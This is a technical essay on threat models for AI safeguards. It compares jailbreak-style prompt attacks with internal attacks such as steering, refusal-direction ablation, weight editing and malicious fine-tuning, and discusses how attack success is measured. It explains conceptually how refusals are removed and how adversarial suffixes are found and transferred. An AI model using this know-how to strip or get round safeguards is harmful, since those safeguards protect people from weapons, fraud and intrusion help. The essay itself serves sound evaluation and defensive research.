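# Internal-State Attacks and Prompt Attacks as Threat Models for AI Safeguards

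## Prompt attacks, activation attacks and weight attacks: what each needs and changes

A large language model generates text using its weights, which are billions of numbers that its developer sets by training. Developers build safeguards meant to keep these models from helping with things such as weapons, fraud and breaking into computers. Attackers can try to get around safeguards in two broad ways. A prompt attack, or jailbreak, uses only text, which the attacker gives to an unmodified model. An internal attack, or tampering, changes something inside the model. An activation attack alters the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while it runs, but leaves the stored weights alone. A weight attack changes the weights themselves.

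Developers also have two main ways to release a model. An API-served model stays on the provider's computers, and users reach it only through the provider's interface. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download, run and modify. To find out how badly a safeguard could fail, a tester can attack either kind of model with text or by tampering with its internals, and the results may differ greatly even for the same model. To decide which result should count for which release, we first need to know what each attack requires and where it acts.

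### One request, from input to reply

When a user asks a commercial chat service for help with something dangerous, the service may first run the request through an input filter, a separate classifier that blocks text it scores as harmful. If the request gets through, the service joins it to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), puts both into a fixed template, and splits the result into tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

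From here on the model works with vectors, which are lists of numbers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. Each token starts as a vector called its embedding. Every layer of the network adds its own contribution to that vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. The activations are the values of this total as it passes through the network. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a probability for every possible next token. The service picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete.

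Refusal happens inside this loop, and no separate rule in the program triggers it. After the initial training on very large amounts of text, developers use refusal training, in which they train the model further on example answers and human ratings until a harmful request makes the opening words of a refusal likely. This training changes only the weights, which then turn a harmful request into activations that favour declining. In 13 open chat models, Arditi and colleagues traced much of that effect to one direction in activation space, the refusal direction.

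If the model complies anyway, an output filter may still stop the reply. Input and output filters are system-level safeguards, meaning protections outside the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists further points where a provider can monitor and intervene: the pattern of a user's interactions, the model's internal computations, and its written-out reasoning. Account rules are also system-level safeguards. For example, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the company offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified, requires 30 days of data retention for that model and its more widely available counterpart, Claude Fable 5.2, and can restrict or ban a single end customer of a business that resells access. A refusal can come before any output or partway through a reply.

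A prompt attack enters at the start of this path, so its text must pass the input filter, get the model to comply, and produce a reply that passes the output filter. An activation attack changes the model's activations as it processes the tokens, before it chooses the next word. A weight attack changes the model itself before the request arrives. Neither internal attack affects the filters, but it seldom needs to, because someone who can change a model's activations or weights is usually running the model on their own machine, without a provider's filters.

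### What an internal attack changes

Steering is the simplest activation attack to write down. If r is an activation, steering replaces it with

r′ = r + λv

where v is a fixed vector and the number λ sets how hard to push along it. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, define the operation as an addition at every token position, which means that each shifted activation also feeds into the computation of all the later ones.

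Ablation takes something away. For a direction u of length one, it removes the part of the activation that lies along u:

r′ = r − (r · u)u

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let u be (1, 0), and let two requests produce the activations (3, 4) and (1, 4). Ablation turns both into (0, 4), so later layers lose any information the first coordinate carried about the two requests. Steering by (−3, 0) also turns the first into (0, 4) but turns the second into (−2, 4), so the requests remain as far apart as before. Researchers use both operations on refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, adds a refusal direction to make a model decline and projects it out to make it stop declining.

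A weight attack replaces the parameters θ with new ones:

θ′ = θ + Δθ

Fine-tuning produces the weight change Δθ by training the model further on examples. It is called malicious fine-tuning when the purpose is to remove refusals or raise dangerous capabilities, whether it is done by an attacker or a tester imitating one. Direct editing computes Δθ without any training. Arditi and colleagues showed that a weight edit can be equivalent to an activation attack. Applying the projection above to every matrix that writes into the residual stream prevents the model from writing anything along the refusal direction, which is mathematically the same as ablating that direction at every step while the model runs. The edited model is called an abliterated model. Ablating activations requires control over the running program, whereas editing the weights produces a file that other people can download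 and use with no special skill. Fine-tuning can go further than either, since it can also teach a model things it did not know.

A prefill attack is a borderline case of a prompt attack. The attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, and the model continues from them. The attacker supplies only text and leaves the model unmodified, but the text goes into the reply, which the model normally writes itself. This lets the attacker force an opening that they could only request with an ordinary prompt, but it requires an interface that accepts prefilled replies.

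### Threat models and measures of success

A threat model describes the attacker that a test assumes. It specifies the attacker's goal, access to the system, resources, and knowledge of how the system works. The US standards agency NIST (2025) similarly classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It calls the goal that concerns safeguards "misuse enablement", which means deliberately getting round the technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use.

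Two tests of "jailbreak robustness" can assume quite different attackers. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the attacker sends one prompt, sees one response, and knows nothing of the weights, the system prompt or the filters. In the survey *SoK* (2026), attackers can revise their prompts after each refusal, practise on substitute models, and in one setting read the target's weights and gradients. *SoK* still excludes fine-tuning and prefilling, to focus on failures that come from the model's own behaviour. A good result under the first threat model is weak evidence about the second, and neither covers an attacker who changes the weights.

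The attacker's goal in a threat model also determines what counts as success. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer judged harmful. Each answer is scored yes or no, so the rate depends heavily on who or what does the judging. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a claimed 43% success rate against GPT-4 from simply translating requests into Scots Gaelic. They found that the model had not refused, but its answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent and would have taught an attacker nothing.

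Their StrongREJECT score tries to capture usefulness. A second language model reads the request and the answer, notes whether the answer is a refusal, and grades from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both grades to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer with no content. An answer with a middling 3 for specificity and a full 5 for being convincing scores 0.75. The rubric remains in use, for instance in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), although researchers disagree about how far any such grader can make two studies comparable.

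### Finding an attack and delivering it

An attacker can need more access to discover an attack than to use it. The standard example is the adversarial suffix, a string of apparent nonsense that follows a harmful request and makes the model likely to comply. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) used gradients, which show how a change in the input would change the model's output, to search for such suffixes. Computing gradients takes full access to a model's internals, which the researchers had for two families of open chat models, Vicuna and Guanaco. The resulting suffixes were plain text that an attacker could paste into any chat window.

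Suffixes optimised on open models also worked on the closed models of the day. Over 388 test requests, at least one suffix worked about 87% of the time on GPT-3.5, about half the time on GPT-4, 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% of the time on Claude 2. No single short suffix did better than 47.4% on GPT-3.5, so the 87% depended on trying several. Past a certain point, further optimisation fitted the suffixes more closely to the open models and made them transfer less well.

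Newer results suggest that this kind of transfer happens, but unreliably. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested suffixes that worked on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family on seven other models. They succeeded roughly a quarter to a third of the time within the family but largely failed outside it, with a best rate of 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. (The attacker there hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so the goal differs from getting a harmful answer.) In *Snare* (2026), the success rate of suffixes optimised on a base model fell to zero on lightly fine-tuned versions of that model. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, regard transfer as well established but note that the field has no rigorous account of when and why it happens.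 Attackers may therefore be able to use open-weight models related to a provider's own to develop attacks on its API, but how often those attacks would succeed is hard to predict.

The common labels "black-box" and "white-box" don't reliably separate reading a model's internals from changing them. A white-box attacker in the 2026 survey *SoK* may read the weights to write better prompts but may not alter them, while one in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) may modify any component. An earlier survey with the same short title, *SoK* (2025), puts editing a model's parameters in a different class from using its internals to craft inputs. Under the definitions used here, the suffix is a prompt attack no matter how much internal access was used to find it. A steering vector is an internal attack, and an ordinary API has no field for submitting one.

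### Five levels of access

How much an attacker can do, and which safeguards still stand in the way, depends mostly on how they reach the model.

| Access | What the attacker can do | Safeguards still in place |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Send text as a user | Refusal training, system prompt, filters, monitoring, account rules |
| API with prefill | Also write the system prompt and the start of the reply | Refusal training, though the attacker can start past the refusal; filters, monitoring, account rules |
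| Fine-tuning API | Also change the weights, through a service the provider runs | Filters, monitoring, account rules; refusal training only if it survives the new training |
| Downloaded weights | Read and change weights and activations, run the model privately | Only what the weights themselves can keep through tampering |
| Stolen weights | The same as with downloaded weights | The same, possibly with no preparation for tampering |

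Providers can move a model up or down this list. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once presented prefilling as a way for developers to enforce a format or skip a preamble. By April 2026, the software vendor Agno had recorded in a changelog entry, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it. In October, Anthropic listed prefill and custom sampling settings, which control how the service picks each next token, among the features that can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. NIST counts such limits among the possible defences, though they make the service somewhat less useful to legitimate users.

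A fine-tuning API is an intermediate case because the customer changes the weights without holding them. NIST therefore groups public fine-tuning services with open weights in a category it calls model control. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of a model with this kind of access. The grouping makes sense for refusal training, which fine-tuning can undo, but it understates the control the provider keeps. The altered model still runs on the provider's machines, behind whatever filters and account checks the provider chooses to apply, and the provider can withdraw it.

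None of that remains when an attacker runs downloaded weights. The attacker can even omit the system prompt, which makes some models much easier to attack. When Arditi and colleagues attacked Meta's Llama 2 7B by editing its weights, the success rate was 22.6% with the default system prompt and 79.9% without it, while Qwen 7B showed no such gap. The draft-model paper states that guards before and after the model can reduce jailbreaks in the white-box case as well. This can be true when a company hosts an open-weight model for its customers and runs the guards itself, but an attacker who runs the model on their own hardware will leave the guards out.

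The remaining defense is tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard survives changes to weights or activations. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less to reveal once it stops refusing, or train the model to make later modification harder. They cannot recall a model after releasing it. Bengio and colleagues point out that hosting sites can delete their copies, which hinders casual users, but that a motivated person can still find the model elsewhere and no developer can make users install a corrected version.

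An attacker who steals a closed model's weights can do anything to it that they could do to an open-weight model. Closed models are more capable on average, and their developers may have relied on filters and account checks, which a thief can bypass, to make up for weaknesses in the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

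### Why a failed search proves little

Finding a jailbreak shows that a model can fail in that way, but searching and finding none shows much less. The worst case is the most harmful answer the model would give to any possible prompt, while a test can only report the most harmful answer to the prompts somebody tried. The test result can never exceed the worst case and may fall far below it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) starts its case for tampering tests from the point that input-based testing gives only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour.

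More effort can't close the gap, because there are too many prompts to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 strings of just 20 tokens. Automated search covers a tiny part of that space, and each method covers only the part it was built to search. In the 2023 suffix study, some requests to GPT-3.5 had resisted every suffix, so a researcher reworded them by hand, spending at most 30 seconds on each. Nearly all of them then succeeded. A report based only on the automated result would have underestimated the model's worst case, with no way to tell by how much. NIST likewise warns that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that people with more time, more resources or better luck could exploit, and that new attacks can make a result out of date.

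Che and colleagues borrow a remedy from engineering, where designers test a structure under heavier loads than they expect it to carry; here, tampering would be the heavier load. An attacker who can change the weights as well as the prompt can also leave the weights alone, so the true worst case under tampering is at least as bad as the worst case under prompts. The same does not necessarily hold for the attacks that testers actually run. Fine-tuning is also a search, over changes to billions of parameters, and an attempt that fails to break a safeguard leaves all the other possible changes untested.

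## How attack success is measured and when two rates can be compared

In one published comparison of attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, an attack that varies how the model samples its words, without changing the prompt, had a success rate of 89%, and the adversarial suffix had a rate of 31%. The researchers generated 392 answers per request with the sampling attack and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, but they generated only one answer per request with the suffix. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this to a medical trial that measures survival after two years in one group and after three in the other.

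An attack success rate is usually the share of requests for which at least one attempt works, so anything that gives an attack more chances per request raises the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues say two rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and both are measured accurately. Their analysis covers only prompt attacks. Both conditions are harder to meet for internal attacks, because attackers spend their effort differently and the attacks can change how the model writes.

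### The judge

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, from October 2026, covers eight prompt attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using 50 harmful requests and three judges. The crudest judge is keyword matching, which counts an answer as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third is a larger Qwen3 model that follows the StrongREJECT criteria.

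Attacks that translate the request into a low-resource language, one with little training text, scored 96.0% under keyword matching, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the StrongREJECT-style judge. They ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read 50 of the final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal phrase but also gave no help.

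An attack that wraps the request in fiction scored 37.3% with the StrongREJECT-style judge and zero with the classifier, so the StrongREJECT-style judge isn't always the strictest of the three. The researchers had no independent human labels for these answers, so the disagreement alone can't show which judge was right.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with human labellers. Of 6,642 answers that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, the labellers rated only 1,437 harmful. On a balanced sample of these answers, four other automated judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Judges probably do better in ordinary use, because the sample leaves out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, but the flagged answers determine the success rate.

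A judge can also mislead by making different errors on different models. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of harmful answers caught) × α + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

If two models both give harmful answers to half of requests, a judge that is 80% accurate on each can still report different attack success rates. On the first model, it might catch 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 30% of harmless ones, so it reports 60%. On the second, it might catch 76% and wrongly flag 16%, so it reports 46%. The second model then looks 14 points safer. The same thing can happen when one judge scores a model before and after tampering.

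Attack success rates also depend on which requests are tested. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten "political activities" requests from one benchmark and found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy, so compliance with the other nine is weak evidence about safety.

### The number of attempts

Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.95^50, or about 0.08, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. In general, for a chance p per attempt and n attempts, it is

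1 − (1 − p)^n

The same attack reaches a success rate of 40% after 10 attempts and 90% after 45, so two papers could report these different rates for the same attack on the same model if they allowed different numbers of attempts.

A success rate over many attempts should be compared with the rate for unmodified requests over the same number of attempts, because repetition alone can produce harmful answers. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with highly varied sampling, and got at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of them. In an earlier evaluation, the best of 17 jailbreaks, with about 50 tries each, scored 88% on the same model under a somewhat different judge. In the October study, repeating unmodified requests 100 times at a common default setting gave a success rate of 100% under keyword matching and 50% under the StrongREJECT-style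 judge. An informal reading by the researchers suggested about 42%.

Changing the number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. In the October study, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request initially had a 64% success rate on Vicuna, compared with 32% for the fictional-scenario attack. When both attacks were limited to five candidate answers per request, the fictional-scenario attack had the higher rate, 66% to 16%. The limit also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

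*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran a cleaner test by counting every call to the target model and comparing attacks at the same number of calls. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack that uses a second model to refine its prompts had a success rate of 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for an attack based on random variation. After 100 calls, the refinement attack had reached 91.5% and the random attack 96.0%.

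The formula for repeated attempts assumes that every attempt on a request has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. An attacker who learns from refusals can succeed more often than the formula predicts. A provider that notices the attempts can also prevent later ones, and He and colleagues point to rate limits, abuse detection and account suspensions. The judge audit left out proprietary models partly because harmful queries often got the researchers' accounts suspended, a risk that an attacker running downloaded weights does not face.

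The attempts must also differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test that repeatedly sent a fixed prompt to a model set to answer deterministically, so a hundred "attempts" were close to one attempt repeated. It suggests checking for this by counting the distinct answers.

Applying the formula to a whole benchmark also assumes that all requests are equally easy to break. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success on half the requests and no chance on the other half, the average is still 5%, but 50 attempts break about 50% of the requests, not the 92% the formula predicts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the chance varies across requests. From 100 attempts per request, its method predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage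 points. A simpler method, which applies the formula to each request's observed rate, was off by 12 points, partly because it assigns no chance of success to requests that weren't broken in the first 100 attempts.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers as harmful, independently each time, a model that never complies will still show a 63% success rate over 100 attempts. In one comparison from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the random-variation attack had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest after it.

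Internal attacks also involve repeated attempts, in the form of different attack configurations. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tampering attacks on open-weight models, tried 40 configurations for each pair of model and attack and reported the most harmful result that stayed within its limit on lost competence. This is a best-of-40 result, even if each tampered model answers each request only once. Comparing it with a single untuned jailbreak would favour tampering.

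### One attack for every request, or a new one each time

Imagine ten harmful requests and three jailbreak prompts. The first prompt works on requests 1 to 4, the second on 4 to 7 and the third on 6 to 9. Each has a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who tries all three succeeds on 90% of the requests. The 2023 suffix study's headline rate for GPT-3.5 was a combined figure of this kind.

A universal attack works across many requests without further search. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) calls a jailbreak universal only if its success rate is above 75% in at least one area of misuse, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) argues that defenders should also look at the combined success rate of all versions of an attack, because the best single version fails on some requests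 where others succeed.

Internal attacks are usually universal. An attacker fine-tunes a model once and then asks it anything, and ablation typically removes the same direction for every request. These attacks are therefore best compared with universal jailbreaks. Searching for a new prompt for each request is still the right test for finding the worst answer a model can give to that request.

### Compute and money

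Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure how much computation an attack needs to reach a 50% success rate. They count the floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations) used by the target model, the judge, any attacking model and any gradient calculations. On an 8-billion-parameter model without safety training, three prompt attacks all reached 100% success within ten steps. The gradient-based attack needed 59.3 trillion operations per request to reach 50%, while the attack that uses ready-made templates needed 9.2 trillion, the fewest of the three.

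He and colleagues object that nobody outside the provider can count operations for a closed model, and that calls to a monitored API are not equivalent to computation on one's own machine. An operation count can also miss the computation someone else used to find the attack. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that a jailbreak copied from a list would register as requiring no computation.

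An attack's cost in dollars is easier to interpret. Timm and colleagues estimate that in July 2026, finding one universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures assume the attacker already has the team's toolkit.

A weight attack uses most of its compute at the start. If tampering takes F units of compute once and each later request takes c, then n requests take F + nc. A prompt search that takes s per request uses ns in total, so tampering uses less compute once n exceeds F / (s − c), provided s is larger than c. The comparison can therefore favour the prompt attack on a single request and tampering on a thousand. For activation attacks, *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) counts the extra internal passes through the model as well as the visible queries, since counting queries alone would understate the compute used.

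### Damage to the model's competence

An attack can remove a model's refusals and also make it much less capable. The StrongREJECT score only partly detects this, because an answer can be specific, convincing and wrong. Hossain and colleagues therefore count a tampering result only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, falls by at most 10% relative to where it started. Qwen3-8B started at 59%, so it could fall to about 53%. When they dropped the limit and maximised harmfulness alone, full fine-tuning took it down to 18%. The resulting model complies readily but may have little dangerous help left to give. (The limit does not rescue the safeguards: all 21 models they tested could still be tampered with inside it.)

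A multiple-choice test can miss some kinds of damage. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) found that standard ablation of the refusal direction made Gemma 2 9B collapse into repetition on half of harmful requests. Its score on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, changed by less than a point, because picking one of four letters is much easier than writing a coherent answer. They recommend reporting a collapse rate, the share of answers that degenerate into repetition, which they detect by measuring how much a file-compression program can shrink each answer. They also apply a fluency filter, which counts every collapsed answer as a failed attack.

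The filter matters because judges can disagree completely about collapsed text. On the same 120 collapsed answers, one standard judge rated 1.7% harmful and another rated 98.3% harmful. Under the second judge, standard ablation appeared to beat a modified version by 64.8% to 18.4%. Applying the filter eliminated this 46-point gap, with rates of 15.8% for standard ablation and 17.3% for the modified version.

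Prompt attacks also make a model less useful to the attacker, a loss that *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) named the "jailbreak tax". In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues wrapped science questions in 28 jailbreaks and measured how far accuracy fell on five tests. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7%. Losses were larger on tests that needed more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss of accuracy for protection.

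The average jailbreak of Haiku would have failed a 10% limit like the one in TamperBench. A study that applies the limit only to tampering therefore gives prompt attacks an advantage. This advantage is likely to be largest on weaker models, which researchers most often use to compare the two kinds of attack.

### A checklist for the figures that follow

Before using two rates to rank attacks or models, check:

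- **Judge:** What counted as success, and did anyone compare the judge with human ratings on this kind of output?
- **Attempts:** How many tries did each request get, and how did unmodified requests do with the same number? For tampering, how many configurations did the testers try?
- **Reach:** Is the figure for one attack used on every request, or for the best attack found for each?
- **Cost:** Does it include finding the attack, and over how many requests does the attacker spread it?
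- **Competence:** Did both kinds of attack face the same limit on lost ability, and did collapsed answers count as failures?
- **Setup:** Were the requests, the model version and the system prompt the same?

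## Theory: whether a successful internal attack implies a successful prompt

Suppose testers steer a model's activations and it answers a request it had refused. If the model is open-weight, anyone with the files can use the same attack. If users can reach the model only through an API, they can't steer it, so the result matters only if it means that some prompt would have worked too. The inclusion argument treats prompt attacks as a special case of internal attacks, so a model that withstands every internal attack must also withstand every prompt. The non-surjectivity result proves that steering puts a model into states no prompt can produce. The two are compatible because the first concerns what follows when internal attacks fail, and the second concerns what follows when they succeed.

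### The inclusion argument

Let h(s, δ) be the harm in the model's reply, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the model reads prompt s and an attacker adds the perturbation δ to its activations. A plain prompt attack has δ = 0. The inclusion argument is that

max over s of h(s, 0) ≤ max over s and δ of h(s, δ)

because the attacker can always leave the activations alone.

This holds for ideal attackers, who always find the most harmful option available to them, but it can fail for real attacks. Che and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and it scored 70% before any attack. The best of their five prompt attacks raised the score to 75%, while the best tampering attack raised it only to 71%. The model still had its knowledge, so tampering had little to restore. They also used eight methods to train copies of the model to forget the material,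 and in every case tampering recovered more than prompts did.

The inequality can fail in practice for several reasons. Testers usually perturb the model while it reads plain requests, not the best known jailbreaks, so their internal attacks don't include the prompt attacks. The search may also produce a poor perturbation, or one that damages the model's competence. Testers can restore the inequality by counting unperturbed jailbreaks among the internal attacker's options, but only for the jailbreaks they know about.

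Searching internally is still useful because some triggers are almost impossible to find from outside. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model behaves badly only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number from a public factoring challenge. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but a tester would have to factor the number to write the prompt, and nobody had published a factorisation. Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe a dangerous kind of input, called a pseudo-input, without constructing one. For this to work, the adversary must be able to find a bad pseudo-input easily if one exists, and the model must still have a realistic chance of behaving well on every pseudo-input.

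Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, applied the idea to activations. Somewhere inside the imagined model, activations must carry the result of the check and determine whether the model behaves well or badly. An adversary that can change those activations can trigger the bad behaviour without factoring anything. But an adversary with too much freedom can always succeed, because large enough changes to the final layer can make any model print any word. Such a success shows nothing about the model's safety. Jermyn therefore suggested keeping the adversary out of the last few layers and limiting both the number of activations it can change and the size of each change. The method could still miss a real danger if a model's internal computations were so scrambled that no modest change had a useful effect.

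### From tested prompts to all prompts

In practice, a tester has a list of prompts and the results of perturbing the activations each one produces. These results would answer the question for all prompts if every untested prompt produced activations close enough to those of a tested one.

Let z(s) be the model's full internal state after it reads prompt s. Suppose that two conditions hold:

1. For every tested prompt t and every perturbation δ of size at most ε, the harm h(t, δ) is at most c.
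2. For every other prompt s, there is a tested prompt t with ‖z(s) − z(t)‖ ≤ ε.

Now take any untested prompt s and a tested prompt t within ε of it, and let δ = z(s) − z(t). This perturbation is small enough for condition 1 to apply. Adding it to z(t) gives exactly z(s), so from that point the model computes whatever it would have computed for s. Therefore

h(s, 0) = h(t, δ) ≤ c

and no prompt can produce harm above c.

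The word "full" matters here because a model writing its reply keeps using the values it stored for every earlier token at every layer. Two prompts that match at only one token and one layer can therefore still lead to different replies.

Suppose states are points on a line, with tested prompts at 2, 4 and 6 and ε = 1. The tests cover everything from 1 to 7. A prompt at 6.8 is safe if the test around 6 found no harm, but the tests don't cover a prompt at 9. Raising ε to 3 would cover that prompt too, but the model would then have to withstand much larger perturbations, and with a large enough ε it will always fail. The argument works only if some ε is large enough to reach every prompt and small enough for the model to pass.

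Nobody can check either condition for a modern language model. Condition 1 is about every perturbation, but an attack finds only the worst one its search came across. According to *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), computing the exact worst case could take several hours or longer for a single example, even on networks with a few hundred hidden units. The paper instead computed a guaranteed upper limit on the worst case, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Condition 2 is about every prompt, and there are far too many to run. Tests could cover them all only if every prompt's internal states were close to those of some tested prompt, with a manageable number of tested prompts, and proving that would require knowing something about the untested ones.

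The derivation also works in only one direction. If both conditions held, a model that passed would be safe against every prompt. If the model fails, the tester has found a harmful state within ε of a tested prompt, but there may be no prompt that produces that state.

### Latent adversarial training

Developers can use the same reasoning to train a model as well as to test it. In ordinary adversarial training, they look for inputs that make the model fail and train it to behave well on them. Latent adversarial training looks for harmful perturbations of the activations instead. Let f be the layers before the point of attack and g the layers after it, so that the unperturbed model computes g(f(x)). For training examples x with desired outputs y, the method chooses weights θ to solve

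min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

where the loss L measures how far the output is from the desired one. The inner maximum is the adversary's search, and the outer minimum trains the model to withstand what the adversary finds.

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) describe attacks on activations as a relaxation of attacks on inputs, meaning an easier version of the same search. They note that real inputs can't produce every internal state, and regard this as an advantage because the extra states might represent failures that developers haven't found. Their explicit aim is to protect against unfamiliar inputs, not to stop attackers who can change activations.

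Casper and colleagues got their strongest results on images. Against 18 kinds of attack held out of training, latent training improved the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy by 68% more than adversarial training on inputs did. For a text classifier, the advantage was about 1%. In text generation, latent training removed planted triggers better on one dataset and worse on another. They also found no principled way to choose the perturbation size ε, which the covering argument depends on.

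They did not test jailbreaks. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) did, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They used a targeted version of latent adversarial training, in which the adversary pushes the model towards a specific harmful answer, not just away from the desired one. They perturbed several layers at once, with a separate size limit for each. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B Instruct.

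| Attack | Original model | More refusal training | Refusal and latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Prompts refined by a second model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Adversarial suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus a suffix | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The adversary in training never wrote a prompt, so these drops are evidence that protection against internal perturbations can carry over to text. They don't isolate the effect of perturbing deep layers, because the model in the last column was also trained against perturbations of its token embeddings. Its MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The automated judge also made many mistakes, and Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the answers it flagged were false positives.

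They could still jailbreak the model by hand, though they found it relatively difficult. We would expect this from the covering argument, because training covered only the perturbations the adversary found, which were limited in size and applied to a limited set of prompts. Training against perturbations also did not make the model safe from activation attacks. Mishra and colleagues found that a version of Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training completely resisted their forced-opening attack but was still vulnerable to steering.

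### Steered states that no prompt can produce

In April 2026, Mishra and colleagues proved that, for a given steered activation, there is almost surely no prompt that would have produced it naturally. "Almost surely" means with probability one, so exceptions can exist but have probability zero. They framed the problem as whether the function from prompts to activations is surjective for steered activations. A function is surjective if every point in its target space is the output for some input.

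Prompts cannot produce every possible activation, because prompts are countable. One could in principle list them all even with no limit on length, and a finite context window allows only finitely many. Each prompt produces a finite number of activations, so prompts can reach only a countable set of points in a continuous activation space. Mishra and colleagues call the rest of the space "holes". If someone marks a million points on a line and then picks a real number at random, the probability of hitting a marked point is zero. Similarly, there is no reason to expect that adding a steering vector to a reachable activation will produce another reachable one.

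But steering vectors aren't random. Researchers usually calculate one by averaging a model's activations over two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtracting one average from the other. The vector therefore depends on the same weights as the activations it changes, and the proof has to show that this dependence doesn't make the vector and the activations line up.

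The proof assumes that the model's weights started as random draws from a continuous distribution, that training took a finite number of steps, and that the model is built from real-analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point. Each of the two contrasting sets must contain at least two prompts. The prompts in a set must not all have the same length, and they must not all have the same token at any position. Ordinary datasets meet these conditions.

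For a pair of prompts s and s′, let r̃(s) be a steered activation and r(s′) a natural one. Both depend on the weights Θ, so the squared distance between them is a function of the weights:

g(Θ) = ‖r(s′) − r̃(s)‖²

The activations coincide if and only if g(Θ) = 0. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and randomly drawn weights fall in such a set with probability zero. Finding one setting of the weights for which g is positive therefore completes the proof.

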